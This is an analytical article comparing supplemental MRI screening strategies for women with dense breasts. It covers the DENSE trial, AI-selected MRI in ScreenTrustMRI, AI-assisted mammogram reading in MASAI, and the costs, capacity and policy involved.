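The Dutch DENSE trial tested whether MRI could find cancers that mammograms miss in extremely dense breasts. *Supplemental MRI Screening for Women with Extremely Dense Breast Tissue* (Bakker, de Lange and colleagues, 2019) reports on 40,373 women aged 50 to 75 with such breasts and a normal mammogram. The researchers randomly chose 8,061 of them to invite for MRI, and the other 32,312 had mammography only. Of the women invited, 59 percent accepted. MRI found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans, about a quarter of the rate in ScreenTrustMRI.

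The main outcome was interval cancer over the next two years. According to AuntMinnie's *Add MRI to breast screening for fewer interval cancers*, there were 20 cases among the women invited and 161 among those not invited. The invitation halved the rate, to 2.5 per 1,000 compared with 5.0. Sixteen of the 20 cases were in women who had declined the scan.

The trial is also the source of a larger figure, a reduction of more than 80 percent in interval cancers among women who had the scan. Those women chose to have it, so comparing them with the whole control group could be misleading. But the researchers randomised women before inviting them, and about 41 percent of those invited declined, so about the same share of the control group would presumably have declined too. Women who declined had 4.9 interval cancers per 1,000. If the would-be decliners in the control group had the same rate, the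 other 59 percent must have had about 5.1 per 1,000, because the rate for the whole control group was 5.0. *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening* compares that 5.1 with the rate of 0.8 among women who had the scan, a reduction of 84 percent.

The calculation also indicates that the Dutch women who accepted had about the same risk as those who declined. The ScreenTrustMRI volunteers, however, may have had more cancer than other flagged women.

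False alarms were slightly less common per scan in DENSE but much more common per cancer found.

| | DENSE | ScreenTrustMRI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 scans | 16.5 | 64.4 |
| Recalls without a cancer diagnosis per 1,000 scans | 79.8 | 105.5 |
| Recalls without a cancer diagnosis per cancer found | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Share of biopsies showing cancer | 26.3% | 50.7% |

DENSE had the lowest detection rate of the MRI studies that Salim and colleagues discuss. A study of women at average risk found 22.6 cancers per 1,000 scans, and a study of women with dense breasts found 31 to 33. The Karolinska rate is two to three times as high as the rates in those two studies, compared with four times the rate in DENSE.

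The second round of DENSE found 5.8 cancers per 1,000 scans, about a third of the first-round rate. If the yield of AI-selected scans fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 64 to about 23 per 1,000.

Many women in DENSE declined the scan for reasons related to MRI itself, such as claustrophobia, according to *Re-attendance in supplemental breast MRI screening rounds of the DENSE trial*. DenseBreast-info's *Can Faster Supplemental Screening Reduce Missed Breast Cancers in Women* (2026) lists cost, scarce scanners and long scan times as further obstacles. A second Dutch trial, DENSE-2, started in November 2024 to study faster scanning. A hospital could address the scanner shortage by combining faster scans with better selection of which women to scan.

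Ultrasound is another option. In the Japanese J-START trial, which Strand describes, researchers randomised women in their forties to mammography with or without ultrasound. Adding ultrasound raised sensitivity from 77 to 91 percent and roughly halved interval cancers. About 90 percent of Japanese women of that age have dense breasts, so offering ultrasound to all of them was close to offering it only to those with dense breasts. MRI finds more cancers than ultrasound, according to a meta-analysis that Salim and colleagues cite.

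### Comparing 19.4 with 4.1

Hall reports that ScreenTrustMRI reduced interval cancers by 19.4 per 1,000 women who had the scan, compared with 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE. Avoiding one interval cancer therefore took about 52 scans in the Stockholm trial and about 240 in the Dutch trial.

The two figures appear to measure the same thing. The 19.4 seems to come from comparing the women scanned (2 interval cancers) with the whole control group (15). In DENSE, there were 4 interval cancers among about 4,760 women scanned (0.84 per 1,000) and 161 among 32,312 controls (4.98 per 1,000), so the same comparison gives a difference of 4.1 per 1,000. Subtracting the rate among women scanned from the rate among women who declined also gives 4.1. In either case, the figure is for women who had the scan.

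MRI reduced interval cancers by 84 percent among the women scanned in DENSE, and by the same proportion in ScreenTrustMRI, based on the reconstructed counts. The absolute reduction was 19.4 per 1,000 women in ScreenTrustMRI and 4.1 in DENSE. This difference comes almost entirely from the rate without MRI, which was about 23 per 1,000 in Stockholm and 5 in the Netherlands. The important question is how much of the difference in rates arose because the software selected women at higher risk of interval cancer.

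The length of follow-up explains little of the difference. ScreenTrustMRI followed women for 27 months and DENSE for two years, but scaling DENSE's rate to 27 months would raise it only from 5.1 to about 5.7. Age could have raised or lowered ScreenTrustMRI's rate, because 129 of the 559 women it scanned were in their forties, when cancer is less common but dense tissue hides more of it. DENSE included nobody under 50. The trials also took place about ten years apart, in programmes with different radiologists and equipment.

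Chance matters more, because the estimate of 19.4 per 1,000 is based on only 15 and 2 interval cancers. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 to 32 per 1,000. Even 7 is higher than the Dutch figure, but the advantage would then be less than twofold.

The test on old mammograms avoids most of these differences because it applied both methods to the same women. The top 8 percent by AI score had about 8 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations, and the top 8 percent by density had about 4. The density figure is close to the 5 per 1,000 in DENSE, but the AI figure is only about a third of the rate in the ScreenTrustMRI control group, so that group's rate looks unusual. Selecting women by AI score probably does prevent more interval cancers per scan than selecting them by density, but twice as many is a safer estimate than nearly five times.

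### How little the two selections overlap

The interim paper gives the density grades of all 59,354 women whose mammograms the software scored.

| Density grade | Women scored | Flagged | Share of grade flagged | Share of all flagged women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,927 | 8 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| B | 19,170 | 358 | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| C | 27,742 | 3,055 | 11.0% | 74.5% |
| D | 5,515 | 682 | 12.4% | 16.6% |

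Selection by extreme density would have picked the 5,515 women in grade D. The software picked 4,103 women, of whom only 682 were in grade D. If its selections had been unrelated to density, about 380 would have been in grade D. Three quarters of the women it picked were in grade C and would not have qualified for the DENSE trial.

The researchers' claim that the software found women across the whole range of breast density is somewhat overstated, because grades A and B made up 44 percent of the women scored but only 9 percent of those flagged. Most of the women it flagged had dense breasts. It flagged one in nine women with dense breasts, and the rate was similar for heterogeneously and extremely dense breasts.

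The software did not flag 4,833 women with grade D breast density, and ScreenTrustMRI offered none of them an MRI. A rough estimate of what MRI would have found is possible if the DENSE detection rate applies in Stockholm and hidden cancers were as common among all flagged women as among the volunteers.

| Women scanned | Number | Cancers MRI would find | Per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged | 4,103 | 264 | 64 |
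| All in grade D | 5,515 | 91 | 16.5 |
| Grade D, not flagged | 4,833 | 47 | 10 |

On these assumptions, AI selection would find nearly three times as many cancers with a quarter fewer scans. But about half of the cancers that MRI could find in extremely dense breasts would be in women who were not invited. Salim and colleagues acknowledge that selecting women by density could catch some cancers that their software misses.

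No trial has randomised women between the two methods. Researchers could compare how many cancers each method finds without randomising, by scanning the women whom only one method selects, because women on both lists would have an MRI either way. In Stockholm that would have meant scanning 3,421 women flagged outside grade D and 4,833 in grade D but not flagged. Comparing how many late-found cancers each method prevents would be harder, because some women in each group would have to go without a scan.

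### Selection by other software

Programs other than AISmartDensity could also select women for MRI. In a study published in *Radiology* in 2025, Suzanne van Winkel and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested Transpara, a commercial cancer detection program, on 2,819 past examinations of 760 women at intermediate risk. The women had all had an MRI scan alongside the mammogram, so the researchers could count the cancers that the program would have missed, which was not possible in ScreenTrustMRI. AuntMinnie's *Using AI with mammography can help select women for breast MRI* reports the results.

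Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10. With a threshold of 5, it would have sent half of the examinations for MRI and caught 31 of the 37 cancers. But 18 of the 37 could be seen on the mammogram, and the program selected all of them. The other 19 could not be seen, and these are the cancers supplemental MRI is meant to find. The program selected 13 of them. Tossing a coin for each examination would select at least 13 of the 19 about once in 12 attempts, so the study is weak evidence that a detection program can find hidden cancers.

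Scanning half of all women is also far more than any screening programme could manage. A threshold of 9 would have selected about 10 percent of the examinations, closer to the share flagged at Karolinska. One of the women, aged 55, had extremely dense breasts, a family history of breast cancer and a large lobular cancer that did not show on her mammogram. Her score was 8, so a threshold of 9 would have missed her. A masking score might have helped in a case like this.

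Yala and colleagues developed Mirai, a model that predicts a woman's future risk of breast cancer from her mammogram. In a retrospective comparison that Strand describes, Mirai had an AUC of 0.67 for cancers over five years. This was only slightly higher than the scores of three cancer detection programs, which were between 0.63 and 0.65, and of the Tyrer-Cuzick model, which relies mainly on a questionnaire and scored 0.61. Among women whose risk it estimated at 3 percent or more, Mirai also predicted about twice as many cancers as occurred. That would be a serious fault if doctors used the predicted percentages directly, but it matters less if they only use the model to rank women by risk.

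An American trial will use Mirai in this way. According to *Mirai-MRI*, the trial's page at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), researchers expect to scan 400 women aged 40 to 89 whose two-year risk is in the top 3 percent. The trial includes women whom radiologists recalled after the mammogram and then cleared with further images, a group that ScreenTrustMRI excluded. UCSF and one other hospital are recruiting, and two more have yet to start.

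The trial has no control group and its main outcome is the number of cancers MRI finds, so it cannot show whether scanning prevents late diagnoses. It could still help show whether the Karolinska detection rate was unusual. At Karolinska's rate of 64 per 1,000, the 400 scans would find about 26 cancers, compared with about 7 at the DENSE rate.

The researchers will also compare women above and below a 20 percent lifetime risk on the Tyrer-Cuzick model, the level at which American guidelines commonly recommend MRI. If many of the cancers found through Mirai are in women below that level, it will have identified women whom doctors would not normally scan. If most are in women above it, doctors might find nearly as many by making better use of the existing questionnaires.

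### AI during the reading

MRI is not needed to detect a cancer that radiologists could have found on the mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could help radiologists find such cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,915 women.

In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Transpara also marked suspicious spots on the images.

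Over two years there were 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the control group, according to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. It does meet the standard the researchers had set in advance, which was that AI would be acceptable if it raised the rate by less than 20 percent.

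Sensitivity rose more clearly, from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, with no increase in the share of healthy women recalled. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The percentages therefore imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without. With AI, they found about 76 more cancers at screening, and there were 11 fewer interval cancers.

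Most of the rise in sensitivity would have occurred even if AI had prevented no interval cancers. If the control group had detected 76 cancers on top of its 262 and still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4 percent. Some of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at the next mammogram, and some might never have caused harm. The types of interval cancer are more encouraging. The AI group had 38 that were more locally advanced or larger than 2 cm, compared with 48 in the control group, and 43 that were invasive and not of the least aggressive subtype, compared with 59. The researchers present these differences as descriptive.

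AI seems to help in dense breasts, but screening still misses more cancers there. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports that sensitivity in extremely dense breasts was 71.1 percent with AI and 60 percent without. Even with AI, it was well below the 80.5 percent for all women. This fits a Norwegian study of 200,000 mammograms by Larsen and colleagues, which examined a later version of Transpara and is described in DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts* (2026). MASAI used one AI program and one make of mammography machine over a single round of screening, so other screening programmes may get different results.

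A much larger trial, EDITH, began in England in November 2026. It will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and has £10 million in public funding (张, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, 2026). Over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026), it will test whether AI can replace one of the two people who now read each mammogram (The New Statesman, *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection*, 2026). At least one radiologist will still read every image, and the National Health Service will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the current method.

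England screens women aged 50 to 71 every three years, so a missed cancer has a year longer to cause symptoms than it does in Sweden. Better reading could therefore prevent more interval cancers in England. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

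### How many cancers would be left for MRI?

If radiologists found more cancers with AI, fewer women with a normal mammogram would have cancer. Radiologists using AI and MRI guided by AISmartDensity could find many of the same cancers, because AISmartDensity's cancer signs score was the highest of its three scores, or tied for highest, in 20 of the 36 women whose cancers MRI found. Radiologists using AI might have recalled some of those women straight away.

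The MASAI figures allow a rough estimate of how many cancers MRI would still find if radiologists read mammograms with AI. Radiologists in that trial found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI, which would be about 85 more among the 59,354 women in the Karolinska programme. If all the flagged women resembled the volunteers, MRI would find about 264 cancers among them. Even if all 85 came from that group, 179 would remain for MRI to find, or about 44 per 1,000 scans. If only a third did, matching the share of future cancers that the software captured in old mammograms, MRI would find about 57 per 1,000.

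These estimates depend heavily on the volunteers being typical. If flagged women in general had half as many hidden cancers as the volunteers, MRI would find about 32 per 1,000 without AI reading. With AI reading, it would find 11 to 25 per 1,000, depending on how many of the 85 were flagged.

The interval cancers in MASAI are a simpler reason to think that MRI would still be useful. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the control group, so on the central estimate nearly nine in ten interval cancers would still occur with AI reading.

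The table compares the three approaches on the same scale. The DENSE figures use the share of Karolinska women in grade D, and the ScreenTrustMRI figures use the interim paper's rates of flagging, consent and attendance.

| Approach | Extra MRI scans per 1,000 women screened | Interval cancers avoided per 1,000 women screened |
|---|---|---|
| MRI for extremely dense breasts (DENSE) | 55 | 0.2 |
| MRI for flagged women (ScreenTrustMRI) | 20 | 0.4 |
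| AI during the reading (MASAI) | 0 | 0.2 |

Sweden has about 2 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, so none of these methods would prevent most of them. The ScreenTrustMRI figure would fall to about 0.1 if flagged women had interval cancers only as often as those flagged in the test on old mammograms. It would rise if more than a third of the invited women accepted. The MASAI figure is the least certain because its confidence interval includes the possibility of no benefit.

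### Reading the flagged mammograms again

A hospital could also ask its radiologists to recheck the mammograms that the software flags. Salim and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024, noting that some of the mammograms looked subtly suspicious in hindsight. They planned a study in which radiologists would reassess all the examinations in the trial.

Hindsight is a problem for any such study, as it was in the experiment by Ciatto and colleagues. The readers should therefore not know which women had cancer, and the study should mix the mammograms of the 36 women with those of women whose MRI was clear. It would be fair to tell the readers that the software had flagged every woman, because a hospital's radiologists would know that too. The study would also have to count the healthy women the readers would recall.

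In the Spanish series of interval cancers, 23 percent had been visible but missed, and another 17 percent had shown minimal signs. If the same shares applied to the 36 cancers, a second reading would find about 8, or about 14 if radiologists also acted on minimal signs. The true number could be higher, because the software selects partly for visible signs of cancer, or lower, because the Spanish reviewers had the benefit of hindsight.

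That would leave 22 to 28 cancers that only MRI could find, or 40 to 51 per 1,000 women still to be scanned. Rereading a mammogram takes far less time than an MRI examination, so a hospital could do it first and offer MRI only to women whose images still looked normal.

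## What a screening programme would need

A hospital that adopted AI-selected MRI would have to plan for its whole screening population, most of whom would not have volunteered for a trial. The trial's rates allow a rough estimate of the workload and the benefit.

### Ten thousand women

Suppose 10,000 women have had a normal mammogram. At the trial's final rate of 7.6 percent, the software would flag about 760 of them. The table shows what would happen if all the flagged women accepted the offer of MRI, and if 34 percent did, as in the trial. In both cases, 16 percent of those who accept never have the scan, which is also the trial's rate.

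| | All accept | 34 percent accept |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned | 640 | 220 |
| Recalled | 109 | 37 |
| Biopsied | 81 | 28 |
| Cancer found by MRI | 41 | 14 |
| Early detection failures avoided | 16 | 5 or 6 |
| Failures remaining among flagged women | 4 | 14 |
| Failures among the other 9,240 women | up to 27 | up to 27 |

Without MRI, the flagged women would have about 20 failures in 27 months. The women who were not flagged would have more, up to about 27, because there are 12 times as many of them. If every flagged woman accepted MRI, the total would fall from about 47 to 31, a cut of a third. If only 34 percent accepted, it would fall by about an eighth.

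A real programme would probably fall in between, because every woman who accepted would get a scan. If 59 percent of flagged women were scanned, as in DENSE, about 450 scans would avoid about 11 failures.

The example assumes that the volunteers resembled other flagged women. If the rate without MRI were 15 failures per 1,000, the lower rate considered earlier, full acceptance would avoid about 9 failures instead of 16. The example also assumes that the "low-risk" women in Gudmundsson's article, who had just under 3 failures per 1,000, were all the women the software did not flag. The trial called its top category "very high", which suggests that there were categories between low-risk and very high. If the low-risk figure excludes women in those categories, the number of failures among unflagged women is higher than 27.

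A programme could reach some of these women by lowering the cut-off, but the additional scans would be much less productive. Even if MRI prevented every failure among the 9,240 women, avoiding each one would take about 340 scans, compared with about 40 among the flagged women.

### What each cancer would cost

Salim and colleagues assume that one MRI examination costs as much as ten mammograms. On that assumption, the cost of finding one cancer, measured in mammograms, is the number of mammograms needed to find it, or ten times the number of MRI examinations if MRI is used.

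| Method | Cancers per 1,000 examinations | Examinations per cancer | Cost per cancer, in mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening mammography | 5 | 200 | 200 |
| MRI after AI selection | 64.4 | 15.5 | 155 |
| MRI for extremely dense breasts (DENSE) | 16.5 | 60.6 | 606 |

On this measure, AI-selected MRI costs slightly less per cancer than mammography and about a quarter as much as MRI in DENSE. Given the confidence interval for the detection rate, the AI figure could be anywhere from 114 to 214, so AI-selected MRI may not be cheaper than mammography.

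The cost comparison leaves out invitations, missed appointments, software, and the ultrasound examinations and biopsies that follow a suspicious scan. It also leaves out repeat scans. Twenty-two women with unresolved findings agreed to have up to three each. If they had all 66, those scans alone would raise the cost per cancer from the equivalent of 155 mammograms to about 174.

Later rounds would matter more. If the yield dropped in the same proportion as in DENSE, to about 23 cancers per 1,000 scans, each cancer found would cost as much as about 435 mammograms. If half of the women scanned in a later round were newly flagged and still had the first-round yield, the cost would be about 230 mammograms per cancer.

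The cost per late diagnosis avoided is higher, at about 400 mammograms, because each one takes about 40 scans.

In *Uitvoeringstoets*, a feasibility study of a national MRI programme by the Dutch public health institute RIVM, Honig, van den Elsen and colleagues (2025) assume a price of €353 per scan. At that price, the 640 scans in the example would cost about €226,000, or €14,000 per failure avoided. Reading the scans, coordinating the programme and checking its quality would cost extra, and these costs would be higher per scan in a smaller programme. Honig and colleagues estimate them at €4.1 million a year for 44,000 scans (about €90 per scan) and €3 million for 7,000 (about €430 per scan).

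### Cost per year of healthy life

Health economists usually compare treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year of life in full health counts as one QALY and a year in poorer health as a fraction of one, so two years at half of full health also make one QALY.

Nobody has published a cost per QALY for AI-selected MRI, but several estimates exist for women with extremely dense breasts. Salim and colleagues cite €37,181 per QALY for MRI every three years, an estimate from the DENSE results. *A Systematic Review of the Cost-Effectiveness of Screening Modalities for Breast Cancer* gives the same figure for MRI every four years. *Breast cancer screening in women with extremely dense breasts* gives €22,500 for MRI every two years alongside mammography. *Economic evaluation of breast MRI in screening* describes an American estimate of $8,798 by Kaiser and colleagues.

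The two European figures probably use different comparisons, which would explain why a QALY seems to cost less when women have more scans. Suppose one MRI programme costs €1 million more than mammography alone and gains 100 QALYs, while a more intensive one costs €2 million more than mammography alone and gains 130. The intensive programme costs about €15,000 per QALY compared with mammography alone, but about €33,000 per QALY compared with the cheaper MRI programme, because the extra €1 million gains only 30 more QALYs. The second comparison is more useful to a health service choosing between the two MRI programmes.

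The estimates also depend on how many deaths MRI prevents, which no trial has measured. The Dutch simulation behind the €22,500 figure predicted 8.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 women invited. The American simulation described earlier predicted only 0.1 to 0.8 when MRI was added to tomosynthesis for women at average risk. If the American figure is closer to the truth, MRI costs many times more per QALY than the Dutch estimate.

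Salim and colleagues expect AI selection to markedly reduce the cost per QALY, because each scan finds nearly four times as many cancers as in DENSE. Dividing €37,181 per QALY by that ratio gives about €9,500. This estimate would be right only if each cancer found brought the same health gain as in DENSE and costs rose only with the number of scans. Finding more cancers also means more surgery and drug treatment, some of it for overdiagnosed cancers. According to Gudmundsson, the researchers say cost-effectiveness still needs study.

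### Scanners and staff

The Dutch study also helps in judging capacity, because it assumes that 8 percent of women have extremely dense breasts, close to the 7.6 percent that the software flagged in Stockholm. At its current cut-off, the software would therefore create about as much demand for MRI as selecting women by breast density would.

Honig and colleagues expect that if 80 percent of Dutch women aged 50 to 74 with extremely dense breasts accept an offer of MRI every two years, the programme would need about 44,000 scans a year. In a 2022 survey by the consultancy KPMG, 35 hospitals and clinics said they could provide 32,000 to 42,000. Longer opening hours would add 26,000.

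Those figures allow for two scans an hour. The Karolinska protocol takes 12 minutes, but staff also have to question each woman, insert a needle and position her in the scanner. At that rate, the 640 scans in the example would occupy one scanner for about 320 hours, or eight working weeks. Hospitals in the DENSE-2 trial consider three scans an hour feasible with a shortened protocol, and at that pace the 640 scans would take just over five working weeks.

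The Dutch hospitals worried more about a shortage of radiographers than of scanners or radiologists. A scanner usually needs two radiographers, and hospitals outside the big cities struggle to recruit them. One proposal is to have an assistant prepare the women while a single radiographer runs the scanner. Reading the scans takes much less time. One study put it at 96 seconds per scan, though radiologists told Honig and colleagues to allow three to four minutes at first.

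A shortage of staff could harm women who are not in the MRI programme. The time between Dutch screening mammograms has grown from two years to about two and a half, largely because screening staff are scarce. Mammography radiographers need more training before they can run an MRI scanner, and hospitals and the screening programme compete for staff. A patient foundation told Honig and colleagues that some women with an inherited risk of cancer wait up to nine months for an MRI, but none of the hospitals interviewed reported a problem with long waiting lists. There are no national figures on waiting times.

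Honig and colleagues suggest longer intervals, a narrower age range or a lottery among eligible women for programmes short of scanners or staff. A hospital using an AI score could instead raise the cut-off and scan only the women with the highest scores. That should waste fewer scans than a lottery if the score still separates higher from lower risk among women who all score near the top. The published trial results do not show whether it does.

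### How often to repeat the scan

The trial offered each woman one supplemental scan, so it cannot show when she should have another. For women with extremely dense breasts, Honig and colleagues report simulations of several schedules between 2030 and 2040. The table includes four of these schedules.

| MRI schedule | Scans per year | Health gain, compared with the first schedule | Overdiagnosed cancers per year | Cost per year |
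|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 years, age 50–74 | 44,000 | 100% | 70 | €19.8m |
| Every 2 years, age 50–64 | 36,000 | 90% | 33 | €16.6m |
| Every 4 years, age 50–74 | 26,000 | 74% | 56 | €13.0m |
| Once, at age 50 | 7,000 | 31% | 5 | €5.4m |

Doubling the interval to four years cuts scans by about 40 percent but the benefit by only about a quarter. Stopping at 64 instead of 74 loses a tenth of the benefit and halves overdiagnosis, because older women are more likely to die of something else before the cancer would have harmed them. This is a reason to reconsider the Karolinska software's age adjustment, which aims to offer MRI to similar shares of older and younger women.

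The second round of DENSE also supports a longer interval between scans. The second scans, done two years after the first, found about a third as many cancers, and all of these were in situ or at stage 1, with no spread to the lymph nodes. *Economic evaluation of breast MRI in screening* reports that false alarms also fell to about a third, from 79.8 to 26.3 per 1,000 scans. Most women seem willing to return, since *Re-attendance in supplemental breast MRI screening rounds of the DENSE trial* reports high attendance at later rounds.

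With AI selection, the interval between MRIs could vary from woman to woman. The software produces a new score after every mammogram, so a hospital could skip the MRI for women who had a clear one within the past four years, unless their cancer signs score had risen. That would avoid repeat scans of women whom the software keeps flagging for dense tissue and inherent risk. But a fast-growing tumour could appear in the meantime without showing on the mammogram, and nobody has tested such a rule.

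### European advice on dense breasts

In 2022 the European Society of Breast Imaging recommended supplemental MRI for women aged 50 to 70 with extremely dense breasts, at least every four years and preferably every two or three. It advised other supplemental imaging where MRI is unavailable. Beyond age, the only criterion is density, so most of the women flagged in Stockholm would not qualify.

The society repeated the recommendation in *ESR Essentials*, which urges health systems to build programmes that can offer these scans. It overstates the findings when it says there is now "level I evidence" that MRI screening reduces mortality cost-effectively in this group. DENSE showed that offering MRI reduces interval cancers, but the claim about deaths comes from simulation.

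When Salim and colleagues published their interim paper in July 2024, no national screening programme had included MRI for women with very dense breasts. The Netherlands has since decided to offer it. In *Besluitvorming MRI voor vrouwen met zeer dicht borstweefsel* (Rijksoverheid, 2025), a letter to parliament, the government promises an MRI after each screening mammogram, with the first scans in 2030. Capacity will limit the number of invitations, so not every eligible woman will get one at the start. A patient association wanted hospitals to offer the scans sooner as part of ordinary care. The government refused, mainly because it feared that a rush would delay scans for women with a lump or an inherited risk.

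In March 2026 parliament asked the government to start telling women whether they have extremely dense breasts before the scans are available. Preparing for this will delay the MRI programme by at least half a year, according to Rijksoverheid's May letter, *Meten en rapporteren borstdensiteit in het bevolkingsonderzoek borstkanker* (2026). Women who ask could start receiving this information in early 2028, subject to advice from the Dutch Health Council and a new permit.

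The government worries that women who learn they have dense breasts but cannot get a scan will ask their doctors for one or pay for one privately. A hospital using AISmartDensity would face the same problem if it flagged more women than it could scan. A very high score could alarm a woman more than learning she has dense breasts, because it means she may already have cancer.

### Approval and testing elsewhere

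Hospitals cannot yet adopt AISmartDensity for routine use. In 2024 it had neither the CE mark that medical devices need for sale in the European Union nor approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Gudmundsson reported in December 2026 that it was still a research tool without approval for clinical use.

The combined score depends partly on Lunit's cancer detection program, so it could shift if Lunit changed how the program scores images, even if the Karolinska and KTH models stayed the same. The developers would have to keep using the same version of Lunit's program or recheck the cut-off after each update.

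Salim and colleagues say the software still needs validation on equipment other than Hologic's. A hospital with another make of machine could start by repeating the Karolinska test on its own old mammograms. If it had to set a new cut-off, it would need to choose the cut-off using one set of images and test it on another.

This takes a lot of mammograms. In the Karolinska test, about 7 in every 1,000 normal examinations were followed by cancer, and the software put a third of those cancers in the top 8 percent of scores. A test with 100 such cancers would need about 14,000 normal examinations and three years of follow-up. Even if the software again put a third of them in the top 8 percent, the confidence interval for that share would run from about 24 to 42 percent. Four times as many examinations would halve the width of the interval.

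The test must also leave out the cancers that radiologists found at the original screening. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a test of a commercial program on 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis examinations. The program had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.72 for AISmartDensity, but its test was easier because it included cancers that radiologists had detected at screening. A program can be good at finding those cancers and still be poor at picking out women whose cancer radiologists missed.

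The next step would be to scan flagged women at several hospitals. A few hundred scans would be enough for a first check of whether the Stockholm detection rate holds elsewhere. At that rate, 400 scans would find about 26 cancers, so finding 10 or fewer would be strong evidence that the rate is lower at those hospitals.

The results could differ even with identical machines. Salim and colleagues warn that they may apply only to programmes with similar screening methods and intervals. Where one radiologist reads each mammogram instead of two, that reader may miss more of the cancers visible on it, and MRI could then find more. MRI might also prevent more interval cancers where women wait longer between screens, as in England. In a population with denser breasts, the software could flag a very different share of women.

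### Adding genetic information

Strand told Karolinska Institutet that the team will next test whether combining the image-based software with genetic information makes the risk assessment more accurate. He did not say which genetic test they will use. One candidate is a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many common gene variants on a woman's risk of breast cancer.

Genes could improve the estimate of inherent risk, but they can't show whether a woman has a tumour now. If about 7 in 1,000 women with a normal mammogram have a cancer that MRI could find, a woman whose genetic score indicated twice the average risk would have only about a 14 in 1,000 chance of having one, well below the break-even rate of about 50 in 1,000. Genetic information would therefore make the most difference for women whose image scores are close to the cut-off.

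Adding a genetic test would also complicate the programme. The present software uses images the hospital already has, whereas a genetic test requires the woman's consent, a blood or saliva sample and a laboratory. She would give the sample only once, because inherited genes do not change, and the hospital could reuse the result after every mammogram. To justify the expense, the researchers would have to show that using images and the genetic test together to select women for MRI finds more hidden cancers than selecting the same number by images alone.
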